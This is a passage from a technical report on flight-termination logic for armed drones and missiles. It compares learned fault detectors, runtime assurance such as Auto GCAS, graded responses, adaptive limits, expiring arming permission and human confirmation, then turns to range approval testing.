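| At least one broken | Normal | Anomaly |
| None broken | Normal | Normal |

All the test flights ran in a simulator using ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. The base training set had 450 readings from a drone flying round the same four waypoints. The team measured false alarms using healthy flights on random routes. The simulated faults were two strengths of wind, an actuator limited to 70% of its capacity, a roll sensor stuck at its maximum, a barometer stuck at zero, and an engine shutdown in mid-air. From the fault flights, the team kept only the readings taken while the fault was present.

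| Test data | Flagged by the rules alone | Flagged by the five models alone | Flagged by the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy flights (false alarms) | 2.33% | 0.58% | 2.33% |
| Wind too strong to finish the mission | 99.40% | 75.07% | 99.40% |
| Lighter wind | 96.93% | 1.17% | 96.93% |
| Weak actuator | 28.08% | 64.25% | 68.08% |
| Stuck roll sensor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stuck barometer | 100% | 2.52% | 100% |
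| Engine shutdown and crash | 98.64% | 91.89% | 98.64% |

The combination detected 93.84% of faulty readings, averaged over the six faults. The learned models raised detection of the weak actuator from 28% to 68%, but the rules alone did just as well on the other five faults. The weak actuator is still the best evidence for the models, because it made the drone slightly unstable in a way that mostly stayed within the mined ranges.

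The majority vote could miss faults. In the lighter wind, the drone shook steadily throughout the flight, so its faulty readings formed tight groups of their own and most of the models classified them as normal. The local outlier factor flagged 96% of them, but the other models outvoted it. It also flagged 87% of healthy readings, so giving its vote more weight would have risked false alarms.

The false-alarm rate is based on very little data. The study reports 2.33% in its main results and 2.92% in its comparison with DronLomaly. These percentages match four and five false alarms in 171 readings, so the difference may be a single reading. If the readings were independent, four false alarms would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 6%.

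On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that a drone can carry, the full check took about 1.3 seconds per reading. OPTICS took up nearly all of that time because it has to be refitted to its training data for every reading. A missile flying at 250 metres a second would cover 325 metres in that time. Without OPTICS, the check would take about 0.05 seconds, but the votes of the four remaining models could tie. The study does not report how long after the start of a fault the first alarm came, which a termination designer would need to know. The check was designed to alert an operator, who has time to look at the drone and judge.

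### Results from real flights

Much of the research on real faults uses ALFA, a Carnegie Mellon University dataset of 47 flights by a fixed-wing drone with a two-metre wingspan. On most of the flights, the engine, rudder, elevator or ailerons failed suddenly. *A Weighted-Transfer Domain-Adaptation Network Applied to Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Fault Diagnosis* reports that the dataset covers 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes of flight after a fault.

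*Federated Flight Anomaly Detection with Self-Supervised Forecasting* (Sezgin, 2026) describes a detector that predicts the next reading from recent ones, using a model fitted only to fault-free data. Sezgin tested it on whole flights that the model had not seen, and varied how it calibrated the anomaly scores and how long they had to stay high to signal a fault.

| Setting | Failed flights detected | Median delay | False alarms per hour |
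|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 87.2% | 0.72 s | 66 |
| More conservative | 82.8% | 3.38 s | 8.17 |

The delays would be acceptable for many drones. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would travel about 170 metres in 3.38 seconds. The false alarms, however, would be too frequent. Even at the conservative setting, a fault-free ten-minute flight would have 1.4 false alarms on average, and if they came at random, about three in four such flights would have at least one. The rate would have to fall by a factor of about 135 for the system to wrongly end no more than 1% of ten-minute flights. Sezgin judges 66 false alarms an hour too many for unattended use.

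At the conservative setting, 85% of the alarms were genuine, partly because 36 of the 47 flights had a failure. If only one ten-minute flight in 100 had a failure, and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 160 would be genuine.

Results also depend on how researchers divide the data. Neighbouring windows from the same flight are nearly identical, so if some go into the training set and others into the test set, a model can score well by recognising the flight. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FG-DeformT*, compared this split with holding out whole flights and found that conventional detectors did much worse on the stricter test. Their own detector still found 94.1% of the faulty windows, and 92.5% of its alarms were correct.

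Those figures look less impressive given that the test data had 13,205 faulty windows and only 2,799 healthy ones. A detector that labelled every window faulty would find all the faults, and 82.5% of its alarms would be correct. If He and colleagues' percentages cover all the windows together, their detector wrongly flagged about 1,000 of the healthy windows, or 36%.

Gong and colleagues claim zero false positives on the ALFA dataset. But they report an average precision of 99.1% for one version of the detector and 99.4% for the other, so a few alarms must have been false in at least some runs. They tested on 15% of the data, which would contain about ten minutes of normal flight. A detector that averaged 18 false alarms an hour would have about a 5% chance of raising none in ten minutes. Even a perfect result on so little data would therefore be almost no evidence that the detector could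 safely end flights.

### Combining two detectors

A designer with two imperfect detectors can let either one trigger termination or require both to agree, the same choice as with two position sources. Suppose that each detector gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy flights and misses 10% of faults, and that their errors are independent.

| What triggers termination | False alarms | Missed faults |
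|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 10% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 1% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 19% |

If either detector alone can trigger termination, a healthy flight continues only if neither raises a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. The pair misses a fault only if both detectors miss it (0.1 × 0.1, or 1%). If both must agree, a false alarm requires both to be wrong at once (0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%), and the pair detects a fault only if each detector does (0.9 × 0.9, or 81%).

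In 10,000 flights with 100 faulty vehicles, the either-of-two rule stops 99 faulty vehicles and wrongly ends 197 healthy flights. Requiring both to agree stops 81 faulty vehicles and wrongly ends one healthy flight. The either-of-two rule therefore stops 18 more faulty vehicles but wrongly ends 196 more healthy flights, which is worthwhile only if a missed termination does at least 11 times as much harm as a false one.

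Requiring two detectors to agree prevents fewer false alarms when the same event can trigger both, just as voting between sensors is less reliable when they share a cause of error. If two detectors each have a 1% false alarm rate and err independently, their combined rate is 0.01%. If a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from gusts that set off both, the combined rate rises to about 0.11%.

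Real detectors can be far from independent, as in the drone study with 44 rules. On the weak actuator, the rules flagged 28.08% of readings and the models 64.25%. If the two had been independent, together they would have flagged 74%, but they flagged only 68% because they tended to flag the same readings.

Requiring detectors to agree works only if each can detect the fault on its own, so it would have failed badly for some of the other faults. The rules alone caught every reading from the stuck barometer, but the models flagged only 2.52% of them, so a unit that needed both a broken rule and a majority vote could have flagged no more than 2.52%.

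A designer can match the response to the strength of the evidence instead of choosing a single rule. If one detector signals a fault, the unit could warn the operator or turn the drone towards empty ground, and it would end the flight only if a second detector also signalled a fault. For faults that only one detector can sense, such as the stuck barometer, that detector's signal alone would have to be enough to end the flight.

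### Unlisted faults and interacting signals

Rule-writers can cover only the faults they think of, and even a known fault can be hard to recognise when each sensor is checked against its own limit. *RESAM* (Al Islam, Ma and colleagues, 2022) studied online forums where drone owners ask for help with flight logs. One owner was afraid to start the motors because of repeated warnings about satellite accuracy, conflicting altitude readings and an unhealthy gyroscope. Forum experts traced the trouble to the power supply, although none of the warnings concerned it. A termination unit that checked each sensor separately could have counted this one electrical fault as three independent signs of danger.

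Al Islam and colleagues also found that ArduPilot's documentation often gives no normal range for a measurement, probably because the range differs between drones. A learned detector can fit the range to each type of vehicle, so nobody has to guess it when writing rules.

This is a good argument for using learned detectors to find and diagnose faults, but a weaker one for letting them end flights, because a model of normal flight measures how unusual a reading is, not how dangerous it is. A drone that dodges a missile for the first time may produce its highest score yet while working perfectly, and one that smoothly follows a false position towards a city may produce a low score.

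The tests also have not shown that learned detectors can catch unlisted faults in general. Researchers have to choose the faults they inject, and they usually choose familiar ones such as a dead engine or a chipped blade. If a detector trained only on healthy flights catches these, that is limited evidence that it would catch a cracked fuel line or a software error.

### Few failures to learn from

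Healthy flights are easy to record, but real failures are rare and dangerous to stage. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that encountering a single natural anomaly may take hundreds of flights. The public datasets reflect this scarcity.

| Dataset | Real flights | Faults | Main limitation for termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFA | 47 | Deliberate engine and control-surface failures | About an hour of normal flight |
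| RflyMAD | 497 | 11 types | Another 5,132 cases are simulated |
| UAV-SEAD | 1,396 | Natural position, altitude, mechanical and electrical anomalies | Mostly indoors, and the labels do not give exact start times |

Fewer than one in ten cases in *RflyMAD* (2023) comes from a real flight. UAV-SEAD is much larger, with over 52 hours of flying and no artificial faults, but satellite position data is available for less than five of those hours. Its labels mark the region where something went wrong, so a researcher cannot use them to measure a detection delay of one or two seconds. All three datasets come from small drones, and two of them only from multirotor drones. A missile programme may have a few dozen test flights in total, and each one destroys the vehicle.

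Small datasets limit complex models most. Khushivant compared simple statistical models with a neural network that reconstructs sequences of readings, using the 18 six-rotor flights described earlier, 12 of them flown with chipped propeller blades. The comparison used the probability that a model gives a higher fault score to a window of readings from a damaged aircraft than to one from a healthy aircraft, where guessing gives 0.5. The statistical models reached 0.862 and the neural network 0.551. Khushivant attributes the network's low score to overfitting, meaning that it had memorised details of the roughly 800 windows available for training.

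Simulation can supply as many failures as a designer wants, provided the simulated vehicle behaves like the real one. Sarker and colleagues generated 580,200 labelled windows from 200 simulated scenarios before turning to real flights. They also describe an earlier method, trained on simulated and real data, that located damaged propellers with over 99% accuracy in simulation and 76.3% in real indoor flights, but had not yet been tested in wind or rain.

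The change to combat conditions would be even harder for the detector to handle. A drone may carry a heavier warhead than it did in training, fly with ice on its wings, or have a hole in its tail that its autopilot can handle. If the detector treats every unfamiliar condition as a fault, it will bring down drones that can still fly, perhaps many at once, when winter weather first turns bad. Engineers can refit the model with the new data, but the result is a different detector and needs approval again.

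### Adversarial inputs

An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even when a person can hardly see the change. Models that take sensor readings can have the same weakness, but exploiting it is harder than editing a picture because the enemy must influence the sensors of a moving vehicle.

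If an enemy pushes the score above the limit, a healthy weapon destroys itself, as it would if jamming ran out a lost-link timer. The enemy could instead keep the score low while the weapon goes off course, which would prevent a necessary termination. A detector that keeps updating its baseline for normal behavior can absorb a slow change, just as an inertial estimate corrected by satellite fixes can absorb a slow drift in those fixes. An enemy could also corrupt the training data, so engineers have to protect the recordings and the fitted model as carefully as the termination codes.

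Fixed rules have some of these weaknesses too. For example, a false position can defeat a geofence. But an engineer can work out from the rule which false readings would trigger it and which would get past it. Testing a neural network that takes dozens of quantities over several seconds can find some dangerous combinations of readings, but cannot show that there are no others. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone might copy the model and search for such combinations at leisure.

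Combining a learned detector with a different kind of sensor makes deception harder. Adding a second model that uses the same readings helps much less, because an input that misleads one model may well mislead the other.

### Explaining a decision

Fixed rules are easier to check before a flight and to trace afterwards. The 2025 drone study measured part of this advantage in a test where 20 computer science students tried to work out what was wrong in simulated flights. Eighteen succeeded when they had the list of broken rules, and three when they had only the raw data. But when the five models raise an alarm and no rule is broken, the user learns only that the models classed the reading as anomalous.

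Wang and colleagues built a system to explain why a window of sensor data looks suspicious. It replaces parts of the window with data from training flights and measures how much the anomaly score changes, which shows the seconds and sensors that contributed most. A large language model then writes a diagnosis that must cite this evidence. Three specialists rated the diagnoses out of five. Without the citation requirement, the diagnoses scored 3.67 for readability and 2.33 for how well the evidence supported them. With the requirement, both scores were 4.67.

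The improvement is encouraging for investigators, since the system is meant to help them review flights afterwards. It would help a range safety officer less. The method shows which readings raised the score on one flight, but Wang and colleagues caution that these are associations and do not establish the cause of a fault. The method also gives no general statement of when the detector will trigger, which an officer has to approve before launch.

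### What fielded weapons are known to do

No fielded weapon is publicly known to let a learned detector trigger termination by itself, but armed forces publish so little that such weapons may still exist. Results from published detectors suggest that this design would be unwise. The best-documented false-alarm rate on real flights is about eight an hour, which is far too high for a detector that can trigger termination by itself.

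A detector with that rate could still be useful if a false alarm did not by itself destroy the vehicle. Suppose each alarm moves the drone's boundary inwards by one kilometre for 30 seconds, and a fixed rule still decides whether to end the flight. Eight false alarms an hour would keep the boundary tightened for about 7% of the time. A healthy drone would be lost only if it were in that one-kilometre strip during those periods, and a drone with a real fault would come down a kilometre sooner.

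## Alternatives to a fixed termination rule

A learned detector that only tightens a boundary leaves the final decision to a fixed rule. Other designs change the decision itself. A monitor can steer the vehicle away from danger instead of destroying it, the system can try milder measures before destruction, or the limit can change during flight. The warhead's authorisation can also expire, or the system can refer the decision to a person.

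### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified monitor, which takes control before the vehicle breaks a safety limit. The best-known version is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha helped to develop in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its parts as an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, but not the advanced controller. Crenshaw (2008) describes a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

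*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. In simplified notation, it is:

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u_b otherwise.

Here u_des is the command from the advanced controller, u_b is the backup command, and u_act is the command that reaches the actuators. The monitor repeats this test on every cycle.

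A state is safe only if the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on, so a state can be unsafe even when nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but which no driver could stop in time. To find the last safe moment to switch to the backup, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state. If the simulated path breaks a limit, the monitor has to switch now.

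The last moment when a weapon can still turn away from a boundary may come after the last moment when it can be safely terminated. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres a second, 1,000 metres above the sea, straight towards a line that its wreckage must not cross. With a 30-degree bank, it needs about 440 metres to turn parallel to the line. If its engine stops and it falls without drag, the wreckage travels about 710 metres. A monitor that waits until the drone is 440 metres from the line to start the turn is therefore too late to terminate it safely. If the rudder is stuck and the drone is terminated at that point, the wreckage lands about 270 metres past the line.

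The monitor therefore has to order the turn early enough to check whether the drone is turning. If that check takes five seconds, the drone covers another 250 metres, and the turn must start about 960 metres from the line. A tailwind of ten metres a second raises this to about 1,160 metres. A monitor that ignored the wind would start the turn 200 metres too late, even if its software had no errors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* warns that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real vehicle deviates significantly from the model. Battle damage could cause such a deviation.

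Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced advance verification of the backup controller with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, their method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. The checks still depend on a model of how the aircraft moves.

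In civil aviation, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe. It also covers off-the-shelf functions not developed to aerospace standards. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the 2017 version to learned components. If a component behaves unexpectedly, a monitor detects this and switches to a safe alternative.

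The practice suits a drone with a learned autopilot better than one with a learned target recogniser, because flight data cannot reveal a targeting mistake. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the check to high-level commands, though only for civil cars. Before the car carries out a command, the framework tests whether it could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A similar check could reject an order that would leave a drone without enough fuel to get clear of a neutral coast.

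### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-tested example of runtime assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. In this system, the pilot takes the place of the advanced controller. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from a group building open-source versions, explains that the monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a collision is imminent, an autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at five g, and then returns control to the pilot.

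In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn of nearly nine g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Airman's *Point of Recovery* (2016), the student was less than four seconds from death.

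Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, gave the higher figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Either count is strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but neither shows how often it intervened needlessly.

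FAA VAIL Project also claims that F-16s have had no crash of this kind since the Air Force installed the system. In April 2018, however, an F-16 of the Thunderbirds display team flew into the ground in Nevada after its pilot lost consciousness, according to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. This crash contradicts the claim if all F-16s count, but it is evidence against Auto GCAS only if that jet had a working system switched on.

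*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three requirements for the system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and they would soon do so if it kept interrupting them. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) notes that pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off needlessly.

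To find out what pilots would accept, the team had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up by hand when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The team measured the limit in seconds before impact, whereas earlier projects had used height. Height is a poor measure because descent rates vary widely. The 2016 student was losing more than 900 feet a second, while a pilot in a shallow descent might lose 50.

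Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the point where pilots would no longer find an automatic recovery premature and the point where the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground. The system has to act within that time. Aviation Today (2018) puts the last point at which an alert pilot could still prevent a crash at 1.5 seconds, so the system can assume an emergency if the pilot has not reacted by then.

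The approach seems to have worked, since 15 test pilots said in interviews that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively. A weapons crew could make the same mistake by planning a route closer to a neutral border because they expect the monitor to turn the drone away.

A destruct rule cannot wait nearly as long as a system that automatically pulls up a fighter. The fighter's system can act later if it pulls up harder, but a stronger explosion does not shorten the wreckage's path. The rule must therefore destroy a fast missile while the missile may still have time to correct its own course.

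The requirement to do no harm also works differently without a pilot. If Auto GCAS cannot verify its attitude data, it switches itself off, which is sensible because a conscious pilot is usually flying the aircraft. An uncrewed weapon that followed the same rule would lose its protection when its sensors became unreliable, with nobody to take over.

Testing was easier too, because a successful recovery leaves the aircraft intact. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flying. Testing a destruct rule that many times with live charges would destroy about 1,600 vehicles.

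The design has not always transferred smoothly to other aircraft. LeClair and colleagues describe an experimental version for light aircraft, built on a NASA software framework that followed the F3269 approach. In 53 flights it caused few needless interventions and avoided terrain in recreations of real accidents, but the tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software. *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations and Flight Test* (Sorokowski, Skoog and colleagues, 2015) applies the design to a small uncrewed aircraft, which is closer to an armed drone.

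Most public military work on runtime assurance still protects crewed aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, from September 2026, reports that the Navy will begin fitting the ground-collision avoidance system to two more aircraft types. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes a project to make fighters dodge anti-aircraft missiles automatically. Neither project deals with a weapon that has strayed towards people on the ground, so the evidence for using runtime assurance in that case is indirect.

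### Graded responses

A graded response starts with the mildest useful action and becomes more severe only if the danger continues. For an armed drone, the logic might first disarm the warhead, then steer the drone towards empty water, and destroy it only if it keeps heading for people.

Each step can have its own threshold. Under the cost rule, the drone approaching a city was worth destroying once the chance of a fault reached 0.5%, because missing a fault was 199 times as bad as losing the drone. If disarming the drone makes a missed fault 100 times less harmful, or about twice as bad as losing the drone, the same rule justifies destroying it only if a fault is at least 33% likely. After disarming, the logic can wait for much better evidence before destroying the drone, so fewer healthy drones are lost.

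This works only if disarming on a false alarm has only minor consequences. A switch that can close again lets the drone resume its attack, but a wiring fault or a forged command could also close it. An irreversible device, such as one that burns through the firing circuit, avoids both dangers but turns every false alarm into a failed strike. The designer also has to be sure that the warhead is disarmed, because the higher threshold for destruction is justified only if it is.

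The steps also take time, and a drone one kilometre from a town cannot spend 30 seconds on each. The logic must be able to skip straight to the last step, and must include criteria for when to do so.

The middle step has been tested on unarmed drones. *Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) describes flight tests of a NASA system that manages the crash of a small drone. An armed drone would need a larger clear area.

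### Limits that adapt

An adaptive limit changes during the flight. It can become stricter near people and account for how accurate the drone's position estimate is.

The simplest version looks up the population at the drone's estimated position, which can be badly misleading. Suppose the best estimate puts an armed drone over empty sea, but there is a 5% chance that it is over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre. The map gives a density of zero at the estimated position, but the probability-weighted average is 100 people per square kilometre. With the casualty areas used for the earlier suburb example, an armed crash would cause 0.5 expected casualties and a disarmed one 0.005. Basing the limit on the average density instead of the best estimate would take this risk into account.

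Low confidence in the sensors can require tightening one limit and loosening another. When a vehicle's position is uncertain, as with the boats off Romania, the boundary trigger needs to come earlier, but the allowed disagreement between position sources needs to be larger. Tying every limit to one "confidence" value could therefore make the vehicle more cautious about the coast but less able to detect a false position.

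Population maps also go out of date, since a beach may be empty in February and hold 10,000 people in August. The FAA's launch rules already make limits stricter before a vehicle crosses a coastline, but launch analysts know the route and can check each limit beforehand. A drone that picks its own route could meet combinations of population and sensor confidence that nobody has reviewed.

### Permission that expires

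Under expiring permission, the warhead stays armed only while the drone holds a valid, authenticated authorisation with an end time. The operator keeps sending new ones. If they stop arriving for any reason, the warhead disarms when the last one expires.

An arming authorisation that expires unless renewed resembles a lost-link timer, but it disarms the warhead and leaves the drone flying. The commander sets one number, the longest time the weapon may remain armed without contact. Suppose the operator sends a new authorisation every minute and each lasts 20 minutes. A drone that enters a 17-minute jammed zone has at least 19 minutes left, so it comes out still armed. But if the commander calls off the attack just after the drone enters, the drone could stay armed for almost 20 minutes and travel nearly 60 kilometres.

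A five-minute authorisation would limit that distance to 15 kilometres, but it would also let the enemy disarm every drone by jamming for five minutes. For a planned strike through heavy jamming, the commander could load a longer authorisation before launch, but would then give up control for longer.

As with self-destruct timers and termination commands, the drone has to keep time on its own clock and reject replayed messages. Also limiting the permission to an area would keep the weapon from being armed elsewhere, but a drone with a false position could still be armed outside that area.

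Permission that expired after six hours would have disarmed the Ukrainian boats well before one reached Constanța, but Romanian crews would still have had to treat that boat as live. Expiring permission would have made little difference in the BrahMos case because, by Pakistan's account, the warhead was already unarmed.

### Asking a person

With human confirmation, the onboard logic detects a problem and an operator decides whether to terminate. This is most useful when the operator has information that the logic lacks, such as a ferry visible in the camera feed or a planned change of target.

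A range officer who is already watching one vehicle may need only two or three seconds to respond, but a drone operator who receives an unexpected question needs longer. If the operator takes ten seconds to notice the question, a minute to compare the camera picture with a map and 50 seconds to consult a supervisor, the answer takes two minutes. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers six kilometres in that time.

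The delay grows when many drones send requests at once. Suppose false navigation signals affect 20 drones that are all 20 minutes from a coast, while their links still work. One operator who spends two minutes on each request will have handled only ten by the time the other ten drones reach land. A hurried operator could approve every request without reviewing it, but that would defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

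The 2016 F-16 incident shows two ways that relying on a person can fail. The student was unconscious and could not have responded to a prompt, and the instructor understood the danger but had no control over the aircraft. LeClair and colleagues therefore require such a system to work without human intervention but let the pilot override it. When there is enough time to object, a weapon could likewise warn the operator of what it is about to do and act unless the operator stops it.

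When the link is down, no operator can answer or object, so the logic has to follow a stored default, which is itself a fixed rule that the designer must choose.

### The same drone under each design

An armed drone that has just lost its link is flying over open sea at 50 metres a second towards a neutral coast. It is programmed to turn 20 kilometres from the shore and attack a ship farther along. Its inertial system puts the coast 60 kilometres, or 20 minutes, ahead, while its satellite receiver puts it 90 kilometres ahead. The autopilot steers by the satellite position.

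The onboard logic cannot determine whether the satellite position or the inertial position is right. If the satellite position is right, the drone is working properly and will turn after 23 minutes and 20 seconds, but if the inertial position is right, it will cross the coast before it turns. All times in the table are measured from the moment the link fails.

The fixed rule destroys the drone if either position source puts it within ten kilometres of the shore, a distance that leaves plenty of room for falling wreckage. The monitor in the runtime-assurance design uses whichever position is nearer the shore and orders a turn one kilometre before the ten-kilometre line. If the shore ahead is populated, the adaptive limit adds the 30-kilometre disagreement between the two sources to the ten kilometres and applies the resulting 40-kilometre limit to the satellite position. The last authorisation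 is valid for 15 minutes.

| Design | What it does | What it gets wrong | What an opponent gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Destroys the drone at 16 min 40 s | Destroys a healthy drone if the satellite position is right | Nothing from jamming the link, but a false position near the shore would destroy the drone |
| Runtime assurance | Turns away at 16 min 20 s and circles offshore | Abandons a good strike if the satellite position is right, and leaves an armed drone circling | Nothing from jamming the link, but a false position can hold the drone offshore until its fuel runs out |
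| Graded response | Disarms at once, turns away at 16 min 20 s, and destroys the drone at 16 min 40 s if the turn fails | Gives up the strike early, perhaps for nothing | A disarmed drone, if its position sources also disagree |
| Adaptive limit | Destroys the drone at 16 min 40 s off a populated shore, but flies on towards an empty one | Destroys a healthy drone, or spares a dangerous one because the map is out of date | Little from jamming the link, but jamming satellite reception makes the position less certain and moves the line outwards |
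| Expiring permission | Disarms at 15 min and flies on | Lets a disarmed drone cross the coast if the inertial position is right, and ruins the strike if it is wrong | A disarmed drone after 15 minutes of jamming |
| Human confirmation | Asks, gets no answer and follows its stored default | Reaches the coast armed if the default is to carry on, or destroys a healthy drone if it is to terminate | Whatever the default action is |

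Off a populated shore, the adaptive limit acts at the same moment as the fixed rule, because moving the line away from land by the full disagreement between the position sources has the same effect as trusting whichever source puts the drone closer to land. The adaptive limit's extra calculation makes a difference only off an unpopulated shore.

No design can guarantee both the strike and the safety of the coast, because the drone has no reliable measure of its position. The designs differ in what they give up. Runtime assurance keeps the drone flying and gives it time to find a third position source, such as a camera view of the shore. But if the monitor followed Auto GCAS's priorities unchanged, it would switch off when the first two sources disagreed, and the drone might fly on to the coast.

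Combining the designs works better here than using any one of them. The permission runs out at 15 minutes, the monitor turns the drone at 16 minutes 20 seconds, and the fixed rule destroys it 20 seconds later only if it has failed to turn and has reached the line. A healthy drone then survives but does not strike, and a drone with a false position stays offshore. An opponent can still prevent the attack by jamming the link for 15 minutes. To avoid that, a commander would have to let an armed drone circle near a neutral country for longer.

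### The case for the fixed rule

Engineers who prefer fixed rules would object that the combined design is much harder to check. With two position sources, each inside or outside the line, the fixed rule has four cases to review. The combined logic must also track whether the drone is armed, whether it is turning, and whether its permission is valid. These three yes-or-no conditions multiply the number of cases by eight, to 32. Three possible human replies raise the number to 96, and an adaptive limit with five population bands and three levels of sensor confidence raises it to 1,440. Many of these cases are impossible or lead to the same action, but someone still has to show which ones.

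Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, argue for keeping safety functions apart from ordinary control. LeClair and colleagues accept that as a system grows more complex, it becomes harder to prove how likely a hazardous failure is, even if the system is fully deterministic. They suggest that certifying Auto GCAS may require departing from the classical methods. A range officer could reasonably prefer a rule that can be certified with those methods.

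Supporters of runtime assurance rely on the same principle. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of that name, Foo writes that reliability improves most with a simple, reliable core, rather than with differences between components. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* adds that the monitor does not become harder to verify when the main controller becomes more complex. The disagreement is therefore about how simple the monitor is. Auto GCAS needs a terrain map, a model of the aircraft and a prediction of its path, while a boundary rule needs only a line and the aircraft's position.

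One compromise is to let the fixed rule override the other designs. They may disarm the drone or turn it away earlier, but they cannot move the line or delay termination. Reviewers can then check the fixed rule almost separately from the other logic. A mistake in that logic may abort a strike unnecessarily, but it cannot stop the fixed rule from triggering termination if the drone crosses the line. However, this compromise rules out any design that sometimes needs to delay termination. A failing drone over a suburb may do the least harm by flying on to farmland, but the fixed rule would bring it down among the houses.

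## Testing and approving the logic

Even the simplest termination rule needs approval before a vehicle can fly under it on a test range. American ranges and other countries use RCC 319, the Range Commanders Council's standard. SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* applies it, with minor changes, at a Swedish rocket range.

Approval begins with the range and the weapons programme going through the standard line by line, deleting what does not apply and recording how the design will meet the rest. If the design cannot meet a requirement and this adds significant risk, the programme needs a waiver. Testing then proceeds in stages. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) explains that ranges certify a missile's termination equipment first as components, then as a module and finally as part of the complete missile.

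An onboard unit's stored rules also need approval. Vandenberg Space Force Base's list of guidance documents, *Flight Termination System*, includes a certification roadmap for autonomous systems and separate guides to validating the mission data load, the file that holds the rules for one flight.

### Component tests

Engineers put components through qualification tests, which overstress sample units that will never fly, and acceptance tests, which check every flight unit.

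The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), draft guidance for lower-risk commercial launches, gives typical test figures. Every flight unit goes through at least eight temperature cycles between −24 and +61°C, or a wider range if the flight requires it, and units with active electronics go through ten more. Each unit is also vibrated for at least a minute along each of three axes. Qualification units are tested at temperatures ten degrees beyond those limits, with at least twice as many of the basic cycles and about 2.8 times the vibration power.

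These tests can detect a cracked solder joint or a battery that loses power in the cold, but they don't check the rules, so a unit loaded with the wrong coastline would pass them all.

### Validating the mission data load

Validation includes checking that nobody has altered the file. Agte and colleagues describe mission data that carries a digital signature for this purpose. But a signature does not catch errors made before signing. If someone types a latitude of 34.12 degrees as 34.21, the signature will still be valid, and the unit will enforce a boundary with one corner ten kilometres out of place.

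The range can find such mistakes by running simulated flights against the file and comparing each result with the expected one. Runs just inside and just outside every edge of the boundary would reveal the misplaced corner. A boundary with 12 edges needs at least 24 runs. The misplaced corner shifts only the two edges that meet there, so runs at the other ten would all pass.

Preconditions need the same testing. The instability rule in the earlier example ends the flight if the missile rotates faster than 40 degrees a second, but only while it is cruising and not in a planned turn. Testing every combination of these two preconditions above and below the limit takes eight runs.

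| Phase of flight | Planned turn? | 39° a second | 41° a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | No | Continue | Terminate |
| Cruising | Yes | Continue | Continue |
| Before cruising | No | Continue | Continue |
| Before cruising | Yes | Continue | Continue |

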